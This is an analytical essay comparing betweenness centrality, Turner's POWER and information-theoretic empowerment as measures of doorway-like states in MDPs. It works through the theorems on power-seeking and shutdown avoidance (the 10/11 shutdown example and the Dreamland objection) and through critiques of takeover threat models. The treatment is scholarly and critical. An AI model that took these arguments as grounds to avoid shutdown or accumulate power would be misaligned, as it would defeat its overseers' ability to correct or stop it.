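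The same applies to the candy game. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner writes that as the agent becomes more farsighted, more goals give it a reason to pass through "the Wait! bottleneck". This is true of this game only because more final states can be reached through wait than without it. If hug were removed, wait would still be the only way to chocolate, but only half of all goals would favour waiting. With hug still in the game, if start led directly to two more kinds of sweet, two fifths of goals would favour waiting.

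The swap relies on the bottleneck condition. If the study had a back door, the robot could collect the study's reward without choosing the right door in the hall, and swapping rewards would no longer guarantee that the right door is the better choice. Theorem 6.6 doesn't apply to the doorway d on the nine-state map for the same reason. The robot can turn round after going through, so it can reach every state after either move from d, including states in room a that it can reach without the door. The theorem requires choices that the agent can't undo, but an agent can go back through an ordinary doorway.

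### What the final version keeps

The final version of the paper drops the term "bottleneck" from the result but keeps a looser form of the condition. In the 2020 version, the two regions could not overlap. Turner and colleagues gave an example in which both actions could eventually lead to the same absorbing state, so the theorem did not apply, even though the symmetry of the graph clearly favoured one action. They conjectured that the theorem would still hold if the agent could enter either region only by taking one of the two actions. Proposition 6.9 of the final version uses this condition for a choice the agent faces in its current state.

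The final version also no longer assumes independent rewards. Turner and colleagues instead consider the orbit of any reward function, which is the set of reward functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. "Most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. In the candy game, suppose a reward function pays 1 in one state and 0 in the other four. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, waiting is optimal if the reward is in wait, chocolate or hug, candy is optimal if it is in candy, and the choice makes no difference if it is in start. Three members of the orbit therefore favour waiting and one favours candy.

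This makes the result more general, since it holds even for a single known reward function, but it also leads to one of Thorstad's objections. An agent maximises the values it has, and we cannot directly predict what it will do by counting rearrangements of those values. The most natural reply is that an agent whose goal favours shutdown is lucky, since a slightly different design or training run could easily have produced one of the more numerous rearrangements that favour avoiding it. Thorstad doubts this for agents with a reasonable capacity to learn values. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could not easily have had the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to that person's options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly makes crime more likely.

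Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they suspect that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the symmetry as a way to represent ignorance. If we know nothing about an agent's final goals, we have no reason to expect it to prefer one outcome to another, so we should treat every rearrangement as equally likely. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random. Equal weights in betweenness are likewise reasonable when a designer has no idea what errands the robot will run, but a designer who has a list of the errands should use it to set the weights.

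### Farsighted agents and shutdown

Environments rarely contain the exact copies that Theorem 6.6 requires. Even the candy game doesn't, because an agent that goes to candy collects the same reward from then on, whereas an agent that waits must first spend a step in wait. But if the agent is farsighted enough, the total reward depends mostly on where it ends up. Turner and colleagues prove that when two actions lead to separate sets of final states, and one set contains a copy of the other plus additional states, the action with the larger set is optimal for more goals. Loops that the agent can repeat forever also count as final states.

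Turner illustrates this with an eleven-state environment from the textbook *AI: A Modern Approach*. The agent can stay in any state indefinitely, but there is one state it can never leave, which can represent shutdown. A farsighted agent will enter that state only if that state has the highest reward. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, the chance of that is 1/11, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions. Adding more states in which the agent can stay brings this share closer to 1.

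The fraction 10/11 applies equally to the other ten states. Each has a 1/11 chance of holding the highest reward, so a farsighted agent is as unlikely to settle in any one of them as in shutdown. But it can pass through those states and leave again, which it can't do with shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the middle of a room. For most goals it won't stay in that spot, but it may well cross it. A doorway is the extreme case, because a great many goals take the agent through it but few make it the best place to stop, and the theorem covers only stopping.

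For the same reason, the theorem can favour different moves from those a bottleneck method favours in the same game. Turner considers a position in Tic-Tac-Toe, with a fixed opponent and goals spread evenly over the final boards. One move keeps five final boards within reach, and every other move ends the game. The move that continues the game is optimal for 50% of goals, compared with 10% for each of the others. Şimşek and Barto's method favoured forks because it gave weight only to wins. If every final board is equally likely to be the goal, a winning move has no advantage over any other move that ends the game early.

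Thorstad uses his Dreamland example to challenge the theorem's reliance on counting states. In the example, designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most reward functions make it optimal to enter. Defenders of the theorem could accept this conclusion, in which case engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would see all the states of Dreamland as much the same. But then the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour, and the fact that shutdown is only one state is no longer a reason to expect agents to avoid it.

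Betweenness has a similar weakness. With equal weights, half of the trips that start from a1 on the nine-state map go through the door. If a programmer redraws room b with eight states instead of four, the share rises to two thirds, even though the building is the same.

Tarsney's argument for survival models an agent's situation as a decision tree and, instead of counting states, compares the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent can bring about from each point. In the simplest sense, one situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the distribution over what happens without it. With some idealisation, a surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others as well. Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly generated utility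 function is more likely to choose the larger set of lotteries.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that results of this kind can be trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then of course it is useful. Tarsney replies that the results are elementary but have consequences. An agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set. If the larger set improves on the smaller one in every direction, any agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk.

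This way of comparing situations also distinguishes reaching a doorway from surviving. A robot at a1 that is certain to reach the door d if it tries already has every lottery available at d, because it can choose to go there. Reaching the door brings some outcomes closer but adds none, whereas being destroyed removes almost all of them.

### Where POWER stops distinguishing states

Turner and colleagues prove something similar about POWER. Suppose that two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and that all rewards lie between b and c. Then

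|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

This was Proposition 4.7 in the December 2020 version. An agent in s can move to s′ and then do whatever is best from there, so starting in the worse of the two states delays it by at most one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, neighbouring states differ in POWER by at most 0.01. On a map like the nine-state one, where every move is reversible, the POWER of all the states therefore converges to the same value as γ approaches 1, so the door's POWER cannot be much higher than any other state's. The door's betweenness stays the same because it depends on the paths and not on γ.

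At γ = 1, an agent that can stay where it is cannot expect any action to increase its POWER, only to preserve or reduce it. At γ = 0, the states with the most exits have the most POWER, so the middle of an open room has more than a doorway. POWER therefore distinguishes states best when the agent is shortsighted or when some moves are irreversible.

Even when states differ in POWER, more goals may favour the action that leads to less of it. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent at A can go to B or straight to C. B leads to one final state of its own and also to C, which leads to two others. A farsighted agent at B can reach all three final states, so with uniformly distributed rewards B's POWER is 3/4, compared with 2/3 for C. But going to B is optimal only if its own final state has the highest reward. Otherwise the agent goes directly to C without passing through B, which makes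 C twice as likely to be the optimal choice.

Inspecting the transition graph is not enough to find all such exceptions. Theorem 5.10 of the December 2020 version shows that which action is more often optimal can depend on how the rewards are distributed, even when they are independent and identically distributed across states. For example, suppose a farsighted agent must choose between a single state where it will stay and a pair of states between which it will alternate forever, so that it compares one random reward with the average of two. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, each choice is optimal for half of goals. On the same graph, if high rewards are more common, so that the chance of a reward below x is x², the single state is optimal for 19/36 of goals, or about 53%. With the mirror image of that distribution, in which low rewards are more common, it is optimal for 17/36,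 or about 47%. The average of two draws tends to lie closer to the mean, which helps when a typical single draw falls below the mean and hurts when it falls above.

Tarsney reaches a parallel result for decision trees. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can choose between two situations that give it different kinds of control. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that hates only one outcome does best in the first situation, where it can guarantee an acceptable result instead of getting one with probability 5/6. An agent that cares for only one outcome does best in the second, where it can get that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. No ranking of the two situations by power can predict which one an agent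 will choose unless something is known about its goals. Tarsney concludes that any general notion of power must either leave some pairs of situations unranked or fail to predict behaviour.

The choice of states also matters. Suppose a programmer includes the agent's full action history in the state, and the agent always has the same number of actions. No two histories lead to the same state, so the graph becomes a tree whose branches all look alike. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state then has the same POWER. The doorway also stops being a bottleneck in the graph, because each route through it now leads to a different state.

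### From optimal policies to trained agents

All these theorems assume an agent that acts optimally, which requires it to know the environment. Turner and colleagues give an example in which this assumption is misleading for an agent that is still learning. Half of the actions at the start lead left, where two final states are both easy to reach. The other half lead right, where there are three final states, but two of them require one exact action each out of an astronomically large number. POWER is higher on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error will in practice find only one final state there, so it can do more on the left.

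Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the policies the agent can actually produce. If the agent can only act at random, its POWER at the starting point (for γ = 1 and uniform rewards) is 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three easy final states, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. The environment doesn't change, so the agent gains this POWER by learning. This version fits the skills of the previous section much better than the original. A robot that would seldom find a doorway by itself can gain a good deal of POWER from an option that takes it there, even though it gains little by standing in the doorway.

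The more ambitious extension drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) summarises work with Prasad Tadepalli on decision procedures that are "retargetable", meaning that changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another. Suppose an agent in the candy game tries to reach one final state, set as its target, but makes a mistake one time in five. Its policy is not optimal, but two of the three possible targets still lead it to wait more often than not. Turner reports that a wide range of retargetable procedures have power-seeking tendencies, and that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. Useful methods of training AI are often retargetable, because developers want to use one method for many tasks.

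This removes an unrealistic assumption about how well agents act, but the argument still relies on counting settings, and developers do not choose settings at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) builds on the same model. Thorstad expects many of the objections to the original theorems to also apply to these extensions.

Turner's 2022 thesis predicts that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, but Turner has since criticised the theory. On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objects that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorems treat the reward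 function as the agent's goal, but in training, reward is a signal that changes the agent's behaviour, and the resulting agent need not be trying to maximise it. Turner exempts the work on retargetability from part of this criticism because it moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically.

The criticism applies less to bottleneck options, because there is little doubt about what a skill does once it reliably reaches its subgoal. The doubt about reward still applies to the agent as a whole, which may or may not come to value the doorway.

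### From open choices to resources

The theorems also do not prove the conclusion that worries people most, that AI systems would take power from humans. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown belongs to a later stage of the argument. It would explain why humans could not easily stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try. An agent with more POWER is better able to achieve its goals, which could include helping humanity or saving the whales.

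As Thorstad reports, Gallow also finds that very capable agents may tend to preserve their choices, but doubts that this would lead them to disempower people. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's choices, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney agrees that agents don't always have to compete for this kind of power. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, each has complete power over the order. Competition arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

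Tarsney thinks the theory predicts most about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such a position is better than the alternatives for nearly every goal, so the gaps in the ranking matter less. Tarsney expects the theory to predict relatively little in a world where many agents hold one another in check, and where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

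In a review of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, John Wentworth argues that the MDP framework makes it hard to define a resource or to identify the part of the world that an agent controls, because it treats each state of the world as a single indivisible object. He suggests looking at how influence travels. For example, players in a real-time strategy game can create, move or destroy units and buildings, but over a long enough period what they can do depends mainly on a few resource counts. Players with quite different goals for later in the game will therefore compete for the same resources now.

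Wentworth's resource counts are more like a doorway than anything in the theorems is. Many possible actions affect the distant future only through a few variables, much as every trip between the rooms goes through d. But this bottleneck is between variables rather than places, and an agent can accumulate what passes through it. Turner accepted Wentworth's criticism.

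## Are bottleneck states also states of high empowerment?

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence its own future. It uses no reward function or goal distribution, so it looks like a more neutral measure of power than POWER. Betweenness counts the routes that pass through a state, while empowerment depends on what the agent can reach from it, so a state can have high betweenness and no empowerment, or the reverse. A doorway seems likely to have high empowerment because an agent standing there can go into either room, but its high betweenness doesn't guarantee that.

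### Actions as messages

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), looked for a single quantity that would be worth having for any animal or machine. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more available choices. Counting an agent's actions would not capture this, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. They therefore treated the environment as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of n actions, then receives it through its sensors when the sequence is over. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information that can get through:

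Empₙ(s) = max I(A₁ … Aₙ ; Sₙ)

Here A₁ … Aₙ are the agent's next n actions from state s, and Sₙ is what it observes afterwards, which the examples below take to be its full state. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing action sequences at random. I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about Sₙ:

I(A₁ … Aₙ ; Sₙ) = H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ | A₁ … Aₙ)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. An agent whose actions don't affect what it observes has zero empowerment.

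In a deterministic world, the calculation reduces to counting states. The actions settle the outcome, so no uncertainty about Sₙ remains once they are known, and the second term is zero. If the agent could end up in any of k states, the entropy of Sₙ is at most log₂ k, which it reaches when all k are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each state and choosing among these sequences with equal probability. Therefore

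Empₙ(s) = log₂ (number of states the agent can be in after n steps)

If the agent is able to stand still, these are simply the states within n steps of s.

When outcomes are uncertain, counting reachable states is not enough to determine empowerment. Suppose two buttons send an agent to two different rooms. If the buttons always work, the agent has one bit of empowerment. If each button sends it to the wrong room 11% of the time, it has about half a bit, and at 50% it has none. The transition graph is the same in the last two cases because either button can lead to either room.

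Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) point out in *Keep Your Options Open* that empowerment captures only what the agent can affect within the horizon of n steps. In a uniform grid, empowerment grows slowly as n increases, but it jumps when the agent comes within reach of an object it can manipulate.

A doorway's empowerment also depends on the horizon. For example, suppose two rooms, each seven squares by seven, are joined by a one-square doorway in the middle of the wall between them. The agent can stand still or move to a neighbouring square, but not diagonally. The table gives the number of squares within reach, with the empowerment in brackets.

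| Horizon | From the doorway | From the centre of a room |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 19 (4.25 bits) | 25 (4.64 bits) |
| 7 steps | 75 (6.23 bits) | 59 (5.88 bits) |
| 20 steps | 99 (6.63 bits) | 99 (6.63 bits) |

Unlike its betweenness, the doorway's empowerment depends on the horizon. At three steps, the walls beside the doorway restrict the agent's movement, so empowerment is higher in the middle of a room. At seven steps, an agent at the centre can reach its whole room but little of the next, while an agent in the doorway can reach most of both. At twenty steps, the agent can reach any square from any other, so all squares have the same empowerment.

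### Empowerment and closeness

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008), wanted to know why empowerment so often picks out places that seem good to be in. They compared it with closeness, which rates a state v by how near it is to all the others:

closeness(v) = (g − 1) / Σ d(v, u)

where g is the number of states, d(v, u) is the length of the shortest path from v to u, and the sum runs over every other state u.

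Anthony and colleagues' first world was an endless grid containing an agent and a box. The agent could stand still or move in four directions, and it pushed the box by walking into it. To get a finite graph, they started the agent on top of the box and followed every possible sequence of 30 actions, which produced 419,121 states. They calculated closeness for every state, then measured empowerment over three, five and seven steps for the states in which the box had not moved.

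Empowerment and closeness correlated strongly where the box was within reach. An agent near the box can change the box's position as well as its own, so it can bring about more states. On one map of the grid, empowerment ranged from 5.92 to 7.79 bits, or about 60 to 220 reachable states. Where the box was too far away to affect within n steps, empowerment stayed constant while closeness still varied. Anthony and colleagues call this the horizon effect.

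The second world Anthony and colleagues tested was an artificial network of 400,000 nodes, in which a few nodes had very many links and most had few. They built it by adding one node at a time and linking it to three existing nodes, favoring those that already had many links. Even two-step empowerment was a good guide to closeness among the most central nodes. At longer horizons, almost every node could reach almost the whole network, so nearly all scores were the same. Anthony and colleagues call a world "boring" if an agent can do anything from anywhere in it. They suggest starting with the shortest horizon and increasing it only until differences appear.

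These results are useful because an agent can calculate empowerment from its immediate surroundings, whereas closeness requires a map of the whole world. But they are not evidence about bottlenecks, because Anthony and colleagues did not measure betweenness. They chose closeness as the kind of centrality conceptually most similar to empowerment, and both measures do describe where the agent can go, while betweenness also depends on where it might have come from.

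In the box world, the state with the most empowerment has a betweenness of zero. Earlier work found that empowerment was highest when the agent stood on top of the box, because it could step down on any side and start pushing. But the agent could never climb back up, so no route between two other states passes through that position.

### What a fixed horizon leaves out

Turner and colleagues considered closeness and empowerment as possible definitions of power and found both inadequate. Closeness depends only on distance, so if the distances are the same, it cannot distinguish a world in which the agent can stay in a valuable state from one in which the agent can only pass through it.

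One of their objections to empowerment is that the choice of n is arbitrary and unrelated to the agent's discount rate. The score may not converge as n grows. For example, suppose a hub has three neighbours, each connected only to the hub, and the agent must move at every step. Starting from the hub, the agent can be at any of the three neighbours after an odd number of steps, but is always back at the hub after an even number. The hub's empowerment therefore alternates between 1.58 bits and zero, although every route between its neighbours passes through it.

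Their other objection is that the measure ignores everything before the final observation. In a simplified version of their example, one traveller chooses between two morning trains, and that choice determines the evening train, while a second traveller chooses the morning and evening trains separately. At either time of day, each traveller could be on one of two trains, so both have one bit of empowerment at each horizon. But the second traveller has four possible days and the first has only two. Only the second is guaranteed to be able to take the scenic train in the morning and the fast one in the evening.

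Turner and colleagues suggested repairing empowerment by measuring what the agent's actions convey about its whole trajectory. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a definition of this kind, which would give the first traveller one bit and the second two. This definition also lets each action depend on what has happened so far, whereas the 2005 definition was "open-loop", meaning the agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits Philippe Capdepuy with a 2011 version in which the agent can respond to its observations as it goes.

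### Having control and using it

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) replaces both the fixed action sequence and the fixed horizon. The agent instead chooses a skill, z, which is a policy whose actions can depend on the states the agent reaches. At each step the skill continues with probability γ and otherwise stops, and S₊ is the state in which it stops. Skills last one step on average at γ = 0.5 and 19 steps at γ = 0.95. A skill is an option in Sutton and colleagues' sense, but without a subgoal. The random stopping time solves the problem of the hub that alternates between odd and even steps. The measure still doesn't distinguish the two travellers, because it depends on a single observed state.

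Ji and colleagues distinguish two quantities that other researchers often call by the same name:

- **Potential empowerment** is the most information that any set of skills starting in a state could carry about S₊.
- **Effective empowerment** is the information that a particular set of skills actually carries.

They illustrate the difference with a hiker on a mountain. A hiker who seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there. One who maximises effective empowerment sets off down the different trails. Most algorithms that learn skills by maximising mutual information maximise effective empowerment from a given starting point. An agent trained this way may therefore never head for a highly empowered state, even if its designers call the method empowerment.

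The main theorem gives potential empowerment a geometrical meaning. Each policy that starts in s produces an occupancy, p, which is the probability distribution of S₊. Let P(s) be the set of all the occupancies the agent can produce from s. Then

Emp(s) = min over q of [ max over p in P(s) of D(p ‖ q) ]

where q can be any distribution over states, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much p differs from q. The formula resembles finding the smallest circle that encloses a set of points. The best q is the centre, and potential empowerment is the radius. For example, suppose three skills each lead with certainty to a different final state, and ignore the time before they arrive. The centre gives each final state a probability of 1/3. Each skill's occupancy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, away from it, which is the same answer as counting the states.

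Ji and colleagues conclude that highly empowered states are central, but the centre in their theorem is a distribution over future states, not a location on the map. Every state, even one in a corner, has a region around such a centre, and the size of that region determines how empowered the state is. Their experiments test whether highly empowered states are also central in the ordinary sense. In an open five-by-five grid, the middle square did have the highest potential empowerment.

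A second experiment shows where the two meanings differ. The agent started at the bottom of a hallway in a five-by-five grid with walls, and a key lay at the top. The agent needed the key to enter certain parts of the grid. Its reward at each step was the potential empowerment of its current state, with γ = 0.99. It learned to go up the hallway, pick up the key and walk back to the middle square. Without the key, the middle square was just as physically central, but the agent could reach fewer places from it.

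Picking up the key is a bottleneck in this world, because an agent without the key must pick it up to reach the closed areas. But empowerment peaks only later, when the agent is on the middle square with the key.

### A lemma about bottlenecks

Ji and colleagues also prove a lemma with the title "Bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states". With slightly different symbols, it is

Emp(s) = max E[ log N(s₊) − log N(s₊ | z) ]

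Suppose the agent repeatedly tries to end up in a particular state s₊, starting each time from s. N(s₊) is the average number of attempts it needs if it picks a skill at random every time, and N(s₊ | z) is the average number if it always uses skill z. E averages over the skills and the states in which they end, and the maximum is over sets of skills. If the agent can reach four exits and has one reliable skill for each, it needs four attempts on average to reach a given exit by picking skills at random, and one attempt with the right skill. Ignoring the time spent at the start, using the right skill reduces the logarithm of the average number of attempts by log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits.

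The proof takes only a few lines. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts is 1/p. The difference between the two logarithms is therefore

log [ p(s₊ | z) / p(s₊) ]

and the average of this quantity is the mutual information between skill and outcome. The lemma rewrites the definition of empowerment in terms of time saved, where time means a number of attempts and not a number of steps. It holds for every state, so it cannot single out bottlenecks, and neither the statement nor the proof defines one.

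If "bottleneck" means a state with high betweenness, bottleneck states do not always have high empowerment. Suppose ten starting states all lead to a gate, and the gate leads only to one final state. All ten routes to the final state pass through the gate, and no other state has any betweenness. But an agent at the gate has only one possible future, so its empowerment is zero. If the agent could have waited in its starting state instead of moving to the gate, its empowerment was higher there.

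The reverse can also happen, as in Turner's candy game. Nothing leads back to *start*, so *start* has no betweenness, while *wait* lies on the only routes to *chocolate* and *hug*. After two steps, an agent that begins at *start* could be in any of three final states, which gives it 1.58 bits of empowerment, compared with one bit for an agent that begins at *wait*.

Ji and colleagues appear to use "bottleneck" differently from Şimşek and Barto, whose bottlenecks are states that lie between others. When they review earlier work, Ji and colleagues describe central or bottleneck states as those from which the agent can easily visit many others, and they cite Gert Sabidussi's 1966 paper, which proposed the closeness formula. It is unsurprising that states with such good access have high empowerment, but lying between other states is a separate property.

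The case for doorways rests on an intuition and some small experiments. The intuition is that an agent in a doorway has to commit to one direction to get anywhere quickly, so its choice of skill makes a large difference to where it ends up. Ji and colleagues tested this in 8×8 grids divided by a wall with an opening either in the middle or in a corner. At γ = 0.5, the central opening had high empowerment. With the corner opening, empowerment was highest in the middle of each half, because few squares lie within a step or two of a corner. At γ = 0.95, empowerment was highest at the opening in both grids.

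This agrees with the seven-by-seven rooms above, where the doorway overtakes the centre of a room in empowerment only at an intermediate horizon. It is reasonable evidence that an opening between two sizeable rooms has high empowerment when the agent looks far enough ahead to use both. Two grids provide little evidence about other kinds of bottleneck, and Ji and colleagues did not compare their results with betweenness.

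They also tested a variant in which the agent picks a new skill whenever the last one ends. Its formula measures the saving in "temporal distance", which accounts for the whole sequence of skills and, unlike the number of attempts, remains meaningful in continuous spaces. The openings again had high values. This formula is also an identity that holds for all states, so the evidence about doorways again comes from the results in the grids.

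### Preparing for unknown rewards

A state that is useful for many goals should leave an agent well placed whichever goal it turns out to have. Christoph Salge and colleagues suggested in 2014 that empowerment has this property and called the idea the AI Empowerment Hypothesis. Ji and colleagues prove a limited version. They suppose that the agent learns a set of skills first, then finds out the reward function and picks the best skill for it. The reward of each state is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero, and in the simplest case the variance is the number of states. If J(s) is the average reward from the best skill, then

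J(s) ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

where I is the effective empowerment of the skills, in natural units of about 1.44 bits. J is therefore at least about half of I.

This result also connects empowerment with POWER. Both J and POWER average the best the agent can do over random goals, but for J the agent can use only the skills it has learned. Since the rewards average zero, the current state's reward adds nothing to the average, and J is at most γ times POWER for the same goals. High empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum level of POWER under this goal distribution.

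A state with less empowerment can be better for adapting to new rewards. Ji and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, two skills lead with certainty to two different final states, so empowerment is one bit. In the second, each of three skills reaches its own target 23 times in 30 and otherwise ends in one of the other two targets, so empowerment is only about 0.57 bits. J is nevertheless higher in the second case, at about 0.95 compared with 0.80, because having a third possible target outweighs the errors. These figures depend partly on the scaling, since the variance of the rewards is 3 in the second case and 2 in the first. With equal variances, J is slightly higher in the first case. But if the three skills hit their targets 80% of the time, J is higher in the second case even with equal variances, although empowerment is only about 0.66 bits.

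The guarantee weakens when some states matter more than others. Ji and colleagues show that it shrinks as reward varies less along the direction where it varies least, and that it can disappear completely. Suppose an agent can choose among a thousand exits, and so has nearly 10 bits of empowerment when γ is close to 1. If each goal it might have rewards all the exits equally, the choice has no value. Thorstad's Dreamland raises a similar problem for POWER.

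In continuous spaces, empowerment can also be high when the choice of outcome makes little difference, because any small region contains infinitely many positions. A robot arm that can place a cup in any of a million distinguishable positions within a millimetre has about 20 bits of empowerment, but hardly any task depends on which position it chooses. Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment can be unlimited even when all the outcomes lie within a distance ε of one point. In that case, if the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, any two skills differ in reward by no more than 2γε. The one bit involved in choosing between two rooms may matter far more to an agent than the 20 bits involved in placing a cup, but empowerment measures only the number of bits.

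### Control as an end in itself

The agent that fetched the key sought empowerment because Ji and colleagues rewarded it for doing so. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue more generally, in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, that very capable agents would seek power both as a means to reward, as Turner and colleagues suppose, and from an intrinsic drive for control.

Their argument concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Self-AIXI is a version that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through all possible plans. Hayashi and Takahashi study a form of it with a penalty for the divergence between the agent's current policy and the optimal one. They then show that the same divergence appears in a formula for variational empowerment,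 an approximation that researchers use because exact empowerment is hard to compute:

variational empowerment = empowerment − divergence from the optimal policy

As the agent learns, the divergence falls towards zero and variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi take this to mean that a universal agent maximises empowerment. In their example, two regions offer the same short-term reward. An agent that cares only about that reward might be indifferent between them, but one that seeks empowerment would choose the region where it has more control.

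The formula doesn't support so strong a conclusion. When the divergence falls, the approximation gets closer to the true value of empowerment, but the true value need not rise, so the agent may not have moved to a state that gives it more control. Hayashi and Takahashi also rely on a proof that Self-AIXI eventually earns as much reward as the optimal policy, so in the long run the agent could not keep giving up reward for control. Their work is entirely theoretical. It assumes unlimited computation and an agent that gives the true environment some probability from the start.

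Designers can make empowerment an end in itself by rewarding it, which changes how the agent treats bottlenecks. If a doorway has the highest empowerment on the map, an agent rewarded for empowerment will go there and stay, while an agent that has to water a plant in the next room will walk through.

Designers can also reward an agent for increasing someone else's empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) considers an assistant that serves a user while a bystander shares the space. It defines an "empowerment-reducing bottleneck closure" as an action that raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's, compared with leaving a passage open. For example, shutting a door might keep the bystander out of the user's way but confine the bystander to one room. The trade-off is part of the definition, so the formal result doesn't show how often assistants would face it.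 But the paper does identify that doorways can be used to control whether others get through, which neither betweenness nor an agent's own empowerment captures.

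## Do betweenness, power and empowerment pick out the same states?

The nine-state map is small enough that all three measures can be calculated by hand. Betweenness ranks the door first. POWER and empowerment can rank it first or last, depending on how far ahead the agent looks, and they rank it below its neighbour a4 if the agent can't come back through it. The calculations below assume that at each step the agent can stay where it is or move to an adjacent state, and that every move succeeds.

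### The door that opens both ways

The agent can travel every route in both directions, so each pair of states needs to be counted only once. Each room has four states, so 4 × 4 = 16 pairs have one state in each room, and the shortest path between every such pair goes through d. State a4 lies between a1, a2 and a3 on one side and d and the four states of room b on the other, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. No shortest path between two other states passes through a1. Some researchers also count a state as lying on the shortest paths that start or end there. Newman points out in *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* that this only adds a constant. Each state is an end of eight pairs, so the scores of d, a4 and a1 would become 24, 23 and 8.

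The door leads a4 by only one trip, and a small change to the map could reverse their order. In Şimşek and Barto's two-room grid, the squares beside the doorway score slightly higher than the doorway because they also lie on trips within their rooms. On the nine-state map, a4 lies on no such trips, since the other states in its room are all adjacent to one another. If a1, a2 and a3 were adjacent only to a4, it would gain three trips and lead the door by 18 to 16.

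For empowerment, the number of states within reach is all that matters.

| | Door (d) | a4 or b4 | a1 and the other inner states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness, in pairs | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Closeness | 8/14 = 0.57 | 8/15 = 0.53 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Empowerment, one step | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Empowerment, two steps | log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits | log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
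| Empowerment, three steps | log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits | log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits | log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits |

The door is the single most empowered state only over two steps, which is enough for the agent to get from there to any state. Over one step, it has the lowest empowerment on the map because it has only two neighbours. Over three steps, a4 and b4 match it, and from four steps on, all nine states are equal.

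POWER depends on the goal distribution. The simplest choice is a single random goal: one of the nine states, each equally likely, is worth 1 to the agent, and each step it takes to get there multiplies that value by γ. Leaving out the case where the agent is already at its goal, which adds the same amount everywhere, the totals are

door: 2γ + 6γ²

a4: 4γ + γ² + 3γ³

The door's total minus a4's is γ(3γ − 2)(1 − γ), which is positive exactly when γ is between 2/3 and 1. On average, an agent with γ = 0.5 would do better starting from a4, which has more neighboring states, while an agent with γ = 0.9 would do better starting from the door, which has no states three steps away. The same comparison with a1 shows that the door ranks last when γ is below about 0.22. These totals rank the states as POWER does when the reward is 1 in one random state and 0 elsewhere.

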